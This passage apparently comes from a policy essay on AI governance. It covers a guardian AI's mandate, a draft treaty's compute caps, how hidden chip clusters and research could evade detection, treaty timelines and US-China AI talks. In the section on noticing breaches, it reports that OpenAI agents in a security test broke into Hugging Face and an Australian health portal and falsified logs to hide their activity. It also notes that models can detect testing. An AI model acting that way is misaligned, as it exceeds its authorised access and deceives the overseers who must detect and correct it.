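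A rival could not distinguish preparation to block a nuclear attack from preparation to launch one. A system that can stop Russia's retaliation would also allow the United States to strike Russia without fear of the response. Even if the American government sincerely promised never to do so, Russia would have to plan for what the system could do under a later government, or after someone altered its instructions. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised a version of this problem in 1972, when they signed a treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. The United States left the treaty in 2002, and Russia has since justified new nuclear weapons partly by pointing to American missile defences.

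A government that expected to lose its second-strike force might build more warheads, give submarine commanders more freedom to fire, or launch on the first warning of an attack. It could also attack the guardian before it was ready. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) argues more generally that states would sabotage a rival's AI project if it seemed likely to give that rival dominance. A state that believes the guardian will work has the same reason to act early even if that belief is wrong.

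An international guardian that treated every arsenal alike would remove some of the fear that one country was using it as a weapon, but it would leave each state with no means of resisting the guardian or whoever gained control of it. States that now rely on nuclear weapons to deter a stronger neighbour would need the guardian to stop ordinary invasions, which the split gives it no authority to do. Neyman's night watchman avoids this problem because it has a much wider mandate that includes preventing invasions.

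### Locks that states agree to

The guardian would need less force if states let it install locks on their nuclear weapons. Some weapons already have coded locks that prevent anyone from arming them without authorisation. In principle, a state could agree that the guardian must also approve each launch. Inspectors would still have to make sure that nobody had kept a few unlocked weapons, which is hard in a large country.

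Submarines make such a lock difficult to accept. If a submarine's crew needed the guardian's approval to fire, an enemy could prevent retaliation by destroying the guardian or jamming its signals. If the lock opened whenever contact was lost, a government that wanted to strike first could cut contact deliberately and launch without approval.

States could choose a lock that blocks a country's first strike but opens after someone uses a nuclear weapon against that country. China and India say they won't use nuclear weapons first, so the idea has some political precedent. This version would leave second-strike forces intact, and a rival would have much less reason to fear it. It would also allow retaliation that could kill millions of people, so the guardian would make nuclear war less likely but couldn't end one. The guardian would have to identify the attacker quickly, and an error could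 open the wrong country's lock.

### Where a narrow mandate becomes military supremacy

The modest version of the mandate covers threats from criminals, terrorists and accidents, and it works through people and governments that have agreed to help. The AI could pause suspicious DNA orders, look for new pathogens in sequencing data, search for smuggled uranium and tell officers that a missile warning looks false. It could do great harm by making mistakes or leaking secrets, but it wouldn't need to overpower anyone. People could switch it off and go back to slower methods, and they may not need a guardian AI at all for most of these tasks.

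A more demanding version would give the guardian access to state laboratories and weapons stores, or the power to block nuclear launches. The guardian would still lack military supremacy as long as each state consented and could withdraw. But this version would offer little protection against a government that had decided to cheat, because that government would refuse access or withdraw first.

To stop a nuclear-armed state against its will, the guardian would have to be militarily supreme. This also applies to biological weapons, since a guardian that raided a secret weapons laboratory in Russia would have to be ready for Russia's nuclear response. A mandate to "block only biological and nuclear threats" could cover different interventions, so governments negotiating the split would have to list the permitted interventions as well as the forbidden weapons. If they left out forcible action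 against nuclear states, preventing a nuclear war would still depend on deterrence and diplomacy.

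## Whether a treaty could detect forbidden AI development

Under the split, governments have to find illegal AI projects themselves, so the treaty protects people only if inspectors can detect what it forbids. The MIRI team's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025, states its limits precisely enough to test whether inspectors could detect violations. Inspectors could probably find a very large illegal project today. But better algorithms keep reducing the computing power such a project needs, so inspectors who began by counting chips would soon have to watch researchers as well.

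### What the draft forbids and how inspectors would check

The draft sets three limits, all measured in the total number of operations (FLOP) that go into training:

- Nobody may train an AI with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP for post-training, which means further training of an existing model.
- Anyone planning to use more than 10²² FLOP must report the run beforehand, hand over the code, give officials supervised access to the data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

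Smaller runs need no permission. Developers can't get under a limit by switching to less precise arithmetic, which lets a chip do more operations per second. The draft counts either the actual operations or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher.

The hardware rules require any group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility. Governments have 120 days to find these clusters and register the location, type, number and connections of the chips, with serial numbers where available. They must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moves a chip. A broken chip counts as working until officials certify its destruction, and inspectors follow new chips from the factory to a declared site.

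At those sites, inspectors could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. They could also require cables that carry little data, because training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than running a finished model. The team expects that developing reliable monitoring devices inside the chips will take two to five more years. Until then, inspectors need continuing physical access, and owners must switch off any chips whose use nobody can verify.

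The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections of undeclared sites per country per year. A country must admit inspectors within 24 hours of a decision by the treaty's Executive Council. But the council decides by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, let a majority of a 15-member council decide. That version was laxer about training runs, which counted as approved if the treaty's agency didn't reply within 30 days.

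*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) also proposes a ban on developing AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, but measured in 32-bit operations. Developers working above 10²¹ FLOP, a tenth of the level at which the MIRI draft requires a report, would have to show that they were following safety rules. Miotti's ban is wider than the MIRI draft's because it also covers possessing and using a system above the cap. Its plan for checking compliance is much less developed. Governments would report their own large concentrations of hardware and promise to negotiate over an international agency and access for independent evaluators.

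### How far sixteen chips can get

The draft lets people keep up to 16 H100s outside declared facilities. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, but chips rarely reach full speed in training. At an assumed 40 per cent of full speed, 16 H100s would perform 16 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵, or 6.4 × 10¹⁵, operations a second. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so they could do roughly 2 × 10²³ operations of training in a year.

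At that rate the chips would reach the reporting threshold in 18 days, the post-training limit in about six months and the main cap in about five years. The MIRI team instead assumes that the chips use faster 8-bit arithmetic at half their full speed, in which case they would reach the reporting threshold in 7.3 days and the main cap in two years.

Training a forbidden model from scratch on 16 chips would take two to five years, which is long enough to make it unattractive. The post-training limit is much easier to break. On the team's assumptions, someone starting from a published model could exceed it in about 73 days on a cluster too small to require registration.

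Larger clusters reach the cap much sooner. The next table gives the team's estimates and the date by which it expects governments to have registered clusters of each size.

| H100-equivalents | Time to the reporting threshold | Time to the main cap | Expected registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | under 3 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | day 1 |
| 1,000 | under 3 hours | 12 days | day 10 |
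| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | never |

Except for the very largest clusters, governments would find each group of chips only shortly before it could finish a forbidden run. If officials took three weeks instead of ten days to find a cluster of 1,000 chips, its owner could already have a forbidden model. The schedule also conflicts with the draft's text, which allows 120 days to register every covered cluster, while the appendix expects the smallest ones to take two years.

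### Finding chips that nobody declares

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcing a compute limit into three tasks: stopping the misuse of monitored chips, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden chips. They expect the first two to remain feasible even if dangerous training comes to need far fewer chips. Inspectors can shut down a declared site as a last resort. Governments can halt the production of new chips because only three firms make the necessary high-bandwidth memory and only one, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Finding hidden chips becomes impractical first, because a smaller facility looks more like an ordinary building. In the eight treaty proposals they reviewed, this task received less attention than monitoring declared sites.

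Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, usually by their cooling equipment. They may miss smaller ones. The MIRI team is unsure whether governments could find 1,000 chips, and thinks that finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Since 1,000 chips can exceed the main cap in 12 days, a forbidden training run already fits in a building that satellites may miss.

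Sales records can help find these smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't show where it is. Epoch AI had located only 15 per cent of the chips, although it was looking for large sites and relied on public sources, whereas governments could demand private records and search buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only what is technically possible and leave out the commercial and legal disputes that would slow a real search.

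A government hiding its own project is harder to catch than a company, because foreign inspectors can't search freely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. Reactors on some aircraft carriers generate about as much electricity, so a state might power a secret site without connecting it to the grid. Chips' computing per watt has also been growing about 1.6-fold each year. If that continued, the same computing would need about 12 megawatts after five years, close to the limit of what satellites can reliably find. The MIRI draft would restrict research on more efficient chips partly for this reason.

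The usual methods may not detect some hidden sites at all. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that inspections would struggle to find underwater data centres, or other well-hidden sites whose operators maintain secrecy. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), it was still unclear whether anyone could build underwater data centres large enough for frontier training, and nobody had seriously investigated how easy they would be to detect.

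A secret data centre still needs builders, suppliers and technicians, any of whom might reveal it. The MIRI draft requires governments to protect whistleblowers and offer them and their families asylum. It also relies on the American and Chinese intelligence services to check independently. These methods make a large secret project risky for the government that runs it, but they can't prove that no smaller one exists.

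### Why a fixed cap becomes less strict

Suppose that better methods divide the compute needed for a given capability by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years, a training run at a fixed cap *C* achieves what would have taken *C* × *g*ᵗ at the start. If *g* is 3, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP three years from now would match one that takes 27 times as much compute today, or 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If *g* is 6, it would match one that takes 216 times as much, or about 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

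Governments could hold the permitted capability steady by lowering the limits at the same rate. At *g* = 3, however, an allowance of 16 unregistered chips would shrink to about 0.6 of a chip within three years, so officials would have to register every chip. Progress had already weakened the cap before anyone adopted it. The MIRI team chose the same 10²⁴ that Miotti had proposed two years earlier, although at *g* = 3 a run of that size could by then do what had needed nine times as much compute when Miotti proposed it.

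Estimates of *g* differ widely. The MIRI team's draft uses a factor of 3, from a study by Ho and colleagues that covered 2012 to 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of about 2 to 6, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that three separate sources put it at around 3 or 4. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate, 16 to 60 for models released between 2023 and 2025. At 60, a fixed compute cap would allow 216,000 times as much effective compute after three years.

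The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues looked at pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. The higher MIRI estimate includes post-training and compares the most efficient models of each period, so it measures how little compute a developer needs to match a capability that somebody else has already reached. That is close to what a treaty violator would want to do, but the evidence is poor. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) attempted a similar comparison and got factors from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, using a method it calls quite unreliable. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the compute needed falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more, and that different statistical assumptions can change some estimates by almost a factor of ten.

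All these figures may also exaggerate what would happen under a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that many measured gains come from using more compute. It attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits depend on scale: the switch from an older kind of neural network to the transformer, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Compute budgets were growing about fourfold a year, so developers kept moving to scales where these changes helped more. A cap would stop that growth, and progress under a fixed limit might then be much smaller than *g*ᵗ suggests. But part of this argument rests on extrapolation, and if it is wrong, a treaty that relied on it would allow more progress than expected.

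### From policing chips to policing research

A treaty can respond to algorithmic progress by lowering the cap or by slowing the progress. Under Miotti's proposal, governments would meet at least once a year to review the cap, which Miotti expects they will have to lower, but the treaty wouldn't restrict research. This works until the cap is low enough to cover clusters that inspectors can't find. Lowering it further would then forbid more training without making that training easier to detect.

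The MIRI team chose the second, though it calls restricting research "normally a bad idea". Its draft restricts four kinds of work:

- methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train;
- ways to spread training over many sites or otherwise evade the compute limits;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal if it didn't advance general capabilities. A division of the treaty's technical body would decide which restricted research to ban and which to allow under monitoring. To check compliance, officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place American and Chinese auditors in high-risk organisations. Any training run large enough to need a report could use only techniques on an approved list.

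*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments might enforce such a ban and explains why it is harder to verify than a limit on training. An earlier study by Barnett found that about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity than eight H100s to develop, or around 10²¹ FLOP in total, a tenth of the draft's reporting threshold. Sixteen H100s at 40 per cent use could perform that much computation in under two days. Scher knows of no way to reliably find all clusters this small.

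Violators would be easier to detect when they tried to use what they had learned. Methods that work in a small experiment often fail in a large one, so violators would have to test theirs at scale. If inspectors monitor every large cluster, they can compare the training code with known methods and ask where an unfamiliar one came from.

Scher lists 28 measures that could help verify a research ban. Eight concern secret projects, 12 organisations that have declared themselves, and five monitored chips, while three try to stop dangerous models and knowledge from spreading. He expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective against secret projects. Governments could also pay informants, as the American financial regulator does. It gives them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

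For declared organisations, Scher favours automated checks that read code and monitor how people use AI models, with human review only when something looks suspicious. These checks could protect trade secrets better than a human auditor who reads everything. But an organisation might trick the software, and foreign inspectors would need proof that the software had examined all the relevant code. An AI that can recognise a new training method may also be able to help invent one, so the inspectors might need the kind of system that the treaty is meant to restrict.

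Some of the other measures are untested or have a poor record. Scientists haven't established that lie detectors work reliably for screening employees. Scher suggests short-notice international searches modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections. Countries can't refuse these inspections, but no country has ever requested one. Tests of finished models might reveal an unexplained jump in ability, but inspectors would need access to the models, and some models can now detect when they are being tested.

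Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. Because few people can advance the frontier, a secret project is easier to expose while it depends on them. Once AI can do the research, the project needs only chips and a copy of a capable model. Scher expects AI to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect.

A research ban could still achieve a lot without catching every violation, because most researchers and investors obey the law. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative. If a tenth of the effort produced progress a tenth as fast, the computing power allowed under a fixed cap would take 30 years instead of three to become 27 times as effective. Progress may not fall in proportion to effort, especially if AI systems replace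 the researchers who stop. Even so, an imperfect research ban may protect the treaty better than repeated cuts to the cap.

A government that can read researchers' files and interview them about their work could also use the treaty as an excuse to harass its critics. Scher leaves open exactly which research to ban, but inspectors would need a fairly clear answer. A better way to select training data for a medical model, for example, might also improve a general one. Such cases could be common, since Epoch AI thinks better data may account for most of what people call algorithmic progress. Scher also warns that improvements to data could be hard to detect.

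### Published models and chips already sold

A treaty can limit new training, but it can't recall models that developers have already published. A trained model is made up of numbers called *weights*. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, according to Barnett, and fit on an ordinary portable hard drive. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more compute than the MIRI draft's cap, and had openly released many of them.

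The strongest published models set a minimum level of capability that will remain available after a treaty takes effect. In June 2026 Scher put the knowledge available from the open-source community at "perhaps several months behind the frontier". This is a rough judgement about methods, not a measurement of models, but it suggests governments can't push the available capability back very far. More models would be published during each month of negotiation, and governments couldn't recall those either. Unpublished models may also be copied, since Scher doubts AI companies could keep theirs from a well-equipped state.

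The MIRI team judged in August 2025 that existing AI was not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence substantially. If that stops being true of published models, inspectors will also have to monitor how people use AI. That could happen before a treaty takes effect if Scher is right about how much research AI will be doing by then. People may also get more out of an old model without further training, by finding better ways to instruct it or letting it work on a problem for longer.

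Chips already sold are a more temporary problem. The MIRI team estimates that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China alone. Governments are unlikely to recover them all, but AI chips usually stay in service for only a few years, and a hidden project couldn't easily replace them if inspectors tracked all new production. Suppose a hidden stock loses half its working chips every two years. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the remaining chips could do 4.5 times as much work after two years as the full stock could at the start. If a research ban slowed progress to a tenth of that rate, they could do only about 0.6 times as much.

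## Whether states can agree and react quickly enough

A treaty on rival AI protects people only if governments adopt it before somebody builds a dangerous system. They negotiate it once, perhaps for years. After that, they have to notice each violation, decide how to respond, and carry out the response before the violator finishes the project.

### How long earlier treaties took

Five well-known agreements on weapons and dangerous chemicals took between two and 17 years from the start of talks to entry into force. The starting dates are partly a matter of judgement. The table uses the first dedicated negotiation or formal proposal, although governments had discussed a nuclear test ban since 1955 and a chemical weapons ban since the late 1960s.

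| Agreement | Start of talks | Signing | Entry into force | From signing to force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 2 months | 5 years |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 20 months | 4½ years |
| Biological Weapons Convention | August 1968 | April 1972 | March 1975 | 35 months | 6½ years |
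| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | 51 months | 17 years |
| Montreal Protocol, on chemicals that damage the ozone layer | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | about 16 months | 2 years |
| Rules on autonomous weapons | 2014 | none yet | none yet | | 12 years so far |

Inspection explains much of the difference. American, British and Soviet negotiators spent years on a complete ban on nuclear tests, but couldn't agree on how many visits inspectors could make to check for underground explosions. In July 1963 they dropped underground tests and finished the text in under two weeks, because each side could detect the remaining kinds of test from a distance. The Chemical Weapons Convention kept its inspectors and took the longest to negotiate. Later talks on inspectors for biological weapons failed. A ban on very large data centres, which satellites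 can see, might go as quickly as the test ban. The MIRI team's draft, which sends inspectors into data centres and auditors into research organisations, is more like the chemical treaty.

Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol quickly partly because they had already negotiated a framework convention on the ozone layer, starting in 1982. It also helped that a few companies made most of the ozone-depleting chemicals, and some of them expected to sell substitutes. Only a few companies build frontier AI too, but they have no obvious substitute to sell unless Aguirre is right that Tool AI could be one.

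Governments have been slowest on the one subject in the table that involves AI. According to The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, more than a hundred states have met in Geneva since 2014 to discuss weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. In March 2026 the chair of the talks, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, expected governments to miss the UN secretary-general's deadline of that year for a binding agreement. Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that on 21 November they extended the talks by two years and promised only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Seven countries had proposed opening negotiations on actual rules, including Brazil, whose ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said, "Diplomats are very slow." Activists accused Russia and the United States, among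 others, of blocking stronger language. The talks require consensus among 128 countries, so any one of them can prevent an agreement.

A treaty on frontier AI wouldn't need 128 parties at the start, so it could avoid some of these problems. But it would still need the United States, which has resisted binding rules on a much narrower use of AI at talks in Geneva.

### What AI does in the meantime

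One common measure of AI progress is the length of task that a model can complete 50 per cent of the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. METR measured this at about 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested three years later. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic says that this length doubles roughly every four months. The UK AI Security Institute found a doubling time of 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), using a stricter success rate of 80 per cent.

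At that rate, the length of tasks AI can do would double four times, a 16-fold increase, in 16 months, the time between the signing of the Montreal Protocol and its entry into force. If the best model could do 16-hour tasks when governments signed, its successors could do 256-hour tasks, more than six working weeks, by the time the rules took effect. Over the two years from the first talks, the increase would be about 64-fold.

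The trend is uncertain, and small differences in the doubling time greatly change the projected increase. METR's table of January 2026 gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, which would mean a more than 40-fold increase in 16 months. The doubling time over 2019 to 2025 was about seven months, which would mean roughly a fivefold increase in the same period. METR has since corrected some recent values downwards by up to a fifth, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Most of those tasks involve software, and a model that can work 16 times as long isn't 16 times as dangerous. Nobody can use these figures to predict when an AI will be able to defeat a guardian. But even after a fivefold increase, a treaty would be regulating quite different systems from those its negotiators had in mind.

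### Where Washington and Beijing stand

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have been talking about AI since Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. The Los Angeles Times describes the follow-up meeting in Switzerland in 2024 as a disappointment. The American delegation wanted to discuss runaway AI, but the Chinese delegation treated the danger as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Biden and Xi did reach their understanding on human control of nuclear weapons in November 2024. The Trump administration then showed little interest in continuing the talks until Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments in spring 2026.

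Talks moved faster after that. In May, Chinese officials confirmed that Trump and Xi had agreed to a formal dialogue on AI, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. By July, officials were planning a first round for September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). After Xi visited Washington that month, both governments announced the dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The two statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. Neither quoted passage limits what anyone may build.

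The United States and China took almost three years after their Woodside meeting to promise a communication channel, and they still had to work out how to use it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, also wanted to know who would be at each end.

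American officials gave different impressions in November of progress in AI talks with China. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said on 10 November that there had been technical-level conversations but nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent sounded more positive in a speech reported the next day. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, quotes him as expecting the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about their differences, according to Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026). Both accounts can be true, since governments can hold useful talks without agreeing on anything.

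Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But the US government broadcaster VOA notes that no written statement from the meeting includes this agreement. Chinese state media's account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control but does not mention military decisions. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and they would still have to decide which operations count as major, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observes. For now there is only an American official's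 account of the agreement, and it concerns how militaries use AI rather than how powerful AI may become.

The latest reports are less encouraging. On 3 December, Kanchwala's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (2026) cited a South China Morning Post report that the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, who had worked on the dialogue together, apparently did not follow it up in Shenzhen. The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, which Trump says Xi will attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

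Both governments also oppose slowing AI down, which the split would require. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that when American company leaders called for a slower pace in September, Trump dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a hoax and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman complained of "fearmongering". China's minister of state security had just published an essay on six major risks from AI, according to Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, so China does acknowledge that AI carries risks. Trump has said that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI, but he also said after Shenzhen that both leaders want regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

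Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in the Straits Times preview of the talks, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship allows, VOA reports. A warning channel lets both countries keep racing, whereas a compute cap would stop them, so success with the channel is weak evidence that they could agree on a cap. But the United States changed its position within weeks because of one alarming model. A worse incident might change it further, although governments can't count on one that frightens them into acting but is mild enough to leave time for negotiations.

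### How long it takes to notice a breach

A government may depend on an AI company to tell it what happened in an incident, and the company may not know at first. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out. The agents had falsified logs to try to conceal their activity, according to VOA.

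In the Medicare portal case, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data, and OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had got into the site. A duty to report incidents shortens only the time between the company discovering a breach and telling the government. It does not shorten the time between the breach and its discovery, when an agent may still be at work.

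Australia, an American ally, had little reason to suspect an attack by the United States, but China might have suspected one. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, asks how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that such an intrusion wasn't deliberate. The planned incident channel is meant for this situation, but it can't work faster than the reporting it depends on. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, then agree with the other on a threshold for sharing those reports. Both countries would probably need technical staff to do this.

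The response to the Chernobyl accident is a precedent for quick agreement between states. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly until 28 April, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Governments then agreed on a convention requiring early notice of such accidents, which entered into force six months after the explosion. They could act quickly because the duty was narrow and no state had to give up a reactor.

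None of this helps much with deliberate cheating. A company that has lost control of an agent may want to warn people, but a government secretly training a forbidden AI won't report it through the channel, so inspectors would have to find the project themselves.

### Deciding and acting before the project finishes

Even after governments learn of a breach, they can take years to agree on a response. Iran's undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz became public in August 2002. The IAEA's board didn't report Iran to the UN Security Council until February 2006, and the council imposed its first sanctions that December. Some of the delay served a purpose, because European governments were trying to negotiate. They had time to do so because an enrichment programme takes years.

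States may have little time to stop an illegal training run. On the MIRI team's estimates, a cluster of 1,000 H100 chips could exceed the main compute cap in 12 days. If intelligence officers needed a week to notice the run, the treaty's council three days to order a search, and the host government a day to admit inspectors, the inspectors would arrive with one day left. If the council took a week instead, they would arrive three days too late.

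That calculation is too pessimistic, because a system that crosses the cap isn't necessarily catastrophic. If a dangerous system needed 100 times as much computation as the cap allows, the same 1,000 chips would take more than three years to train it. A cluster of 10,000 would take about four months, and one of 100,000 about 12 days. A low cap therefore gives governments more time to react, at least to hidden projects of moderate size. But if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a 100-fold margin would disappear in a little over four years.

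The 12-day case would most likely involve a data centre that everyone knows about. A government could announce that it was leaving the treaty, send the inspectors home and start training on its registered chips. Other governments would notice this breakout at once, but they might have less than two weeks to decide on a response and carry it out.

How quickly states could act depends on who controls the hardware. A government can cut the power to a data centre on its own territory within hours, if its laws allow it. It can also restrict exports quickly. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department used an interim rule to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The US didn't need China's consent, and the Chinese foreign and commerce ministries could only object. But export controls affect a rival's future supply and rented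 machines, and have no immediate effect on chips the rival already holds. To stop those within days, other governments would need sabotage or force, and they might not be willing to use either.

### Faster routes

Governments could save time by starting with the few states that hold or make most of the chips. Three countries negotiated the Partial Test Ban, and the treaty took effect two months after they signed. For AI, the essential parties would be the United States, China and the places that make advanced chips, memory and chipmaking machines, mainly Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan. France and China stayed outside the test ban and went on testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. Outsiders to an AI agreement would find it harder to continue the restricted work as long as the parties controlled the supply of chips.

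A small group doesn't help if it leaves out the countries training frontier AI. Campaigners for a ban on landmines gave up on consensus in Geneva, and sympathetic governments wrote their own treaty in 14 months. It entered into force in March 1999, without the United States, Russia or China. According to In den Bosch, some countries might try a breakaway treaty on autonomous weapons too. Such a treaty might shame the major powers into changing their behaviour, but if the United States and China kept training frontier AI, a ban among everyone else would hardly slow its development.

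States could also stop first and negotiate afterwards. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended nuclear tests in November 1958, soon after their talks opened, and kept to the suspension without any inspection agreement until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. A similar freeze on the largest AI training runs would keep AI from advancing much further while diplomats argued over the details. But each country would have to trust that the other had stopped, and neither government currently wants to stop.

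States can also apply a treaty provisionally, before they ratify it. The convention on notice of nuclear accidents allows this from the day a state signs. In an AI treaty, provisional application would suit duties that officials can carry out under existing law, such as counting chips, exchanging lists of data centres and reporting large training runs. It would suit shutdowns less, because the owners of a private data centre could challenge an order that no legislature had approved. Counting chips early would still be valuable, since registration is one of the slower parts of the MIRI team's plan.

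Under the Montreal Protocol, if members can't reach consensus, a large enough majority can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and the change binds every member six months later without new ratification. Governments could use the same method to lower a compute cap. If algorithms improve threefold each year, the permitted capability would grow by a factor of about 1.7 during those six months, which is tolerable if the cap started low enough.

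The most promising way to speed up the decision itself is to authorise some responses in advance. Under the "snapback" rule in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, the old UN sanctions would return 30 days after a participant complained of serious non-compliance, unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto, which normally blocks action, would therefore ensure that the sanctions returned. Britain, France and Germany used the rule on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, though Russia and China disputed that this was legal.

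Thirty days would be too long for an AI treaty if a large data centre could finish a dangerous training run in 12 days. But the treaty could set a shorter period and make the default response temporary. A run that inspectors couldn't verify would have to pause at once until they approved it. A mistaken pause would delay the owner's work and cost money, so governments might accept a required pause much more readily than an automatic order to destroy chips or attack a building. The pause depends on the operator obeying, so it would work well against a careless company but poorly against a government that had already expelled the inspectors.

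Companies can move faster than states when they choose to. Six of them signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House on 29 September 2026. According to TNOnline's *EUA* (2026), they have since promised to have internal safety teams and outside auditors in place by 31 December, and minimum standards for technical controls by 31 January 2027. The accord isn't legally enforceable and sets no caps, but auditors already inside the companies could help detect breaches of a later treaty sooner.

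A guardian might also help governments notice illegal AI projects. Under the split, it would not be allowed to act against rival AI, but its mandate could require it to report any illegal project it came across. Governments would then be slow only in deciding and acting. A guardian with a wide mandate could decide and act itself, though governments would first have to agree to create it.

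## Whether states would enforce the limits and keep to them

A government may learn of a breach in time and still decide that the drawbacks of stopping it are too great. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) call arms control the exception when countries compete over weapons, though they point to many cases in which informal or unspoken restraint worked. Formal treaties have a mixed record. Some governments hid their violations for years, and others kept violating them after everybody knew.

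### Two programmes that outsiders missed

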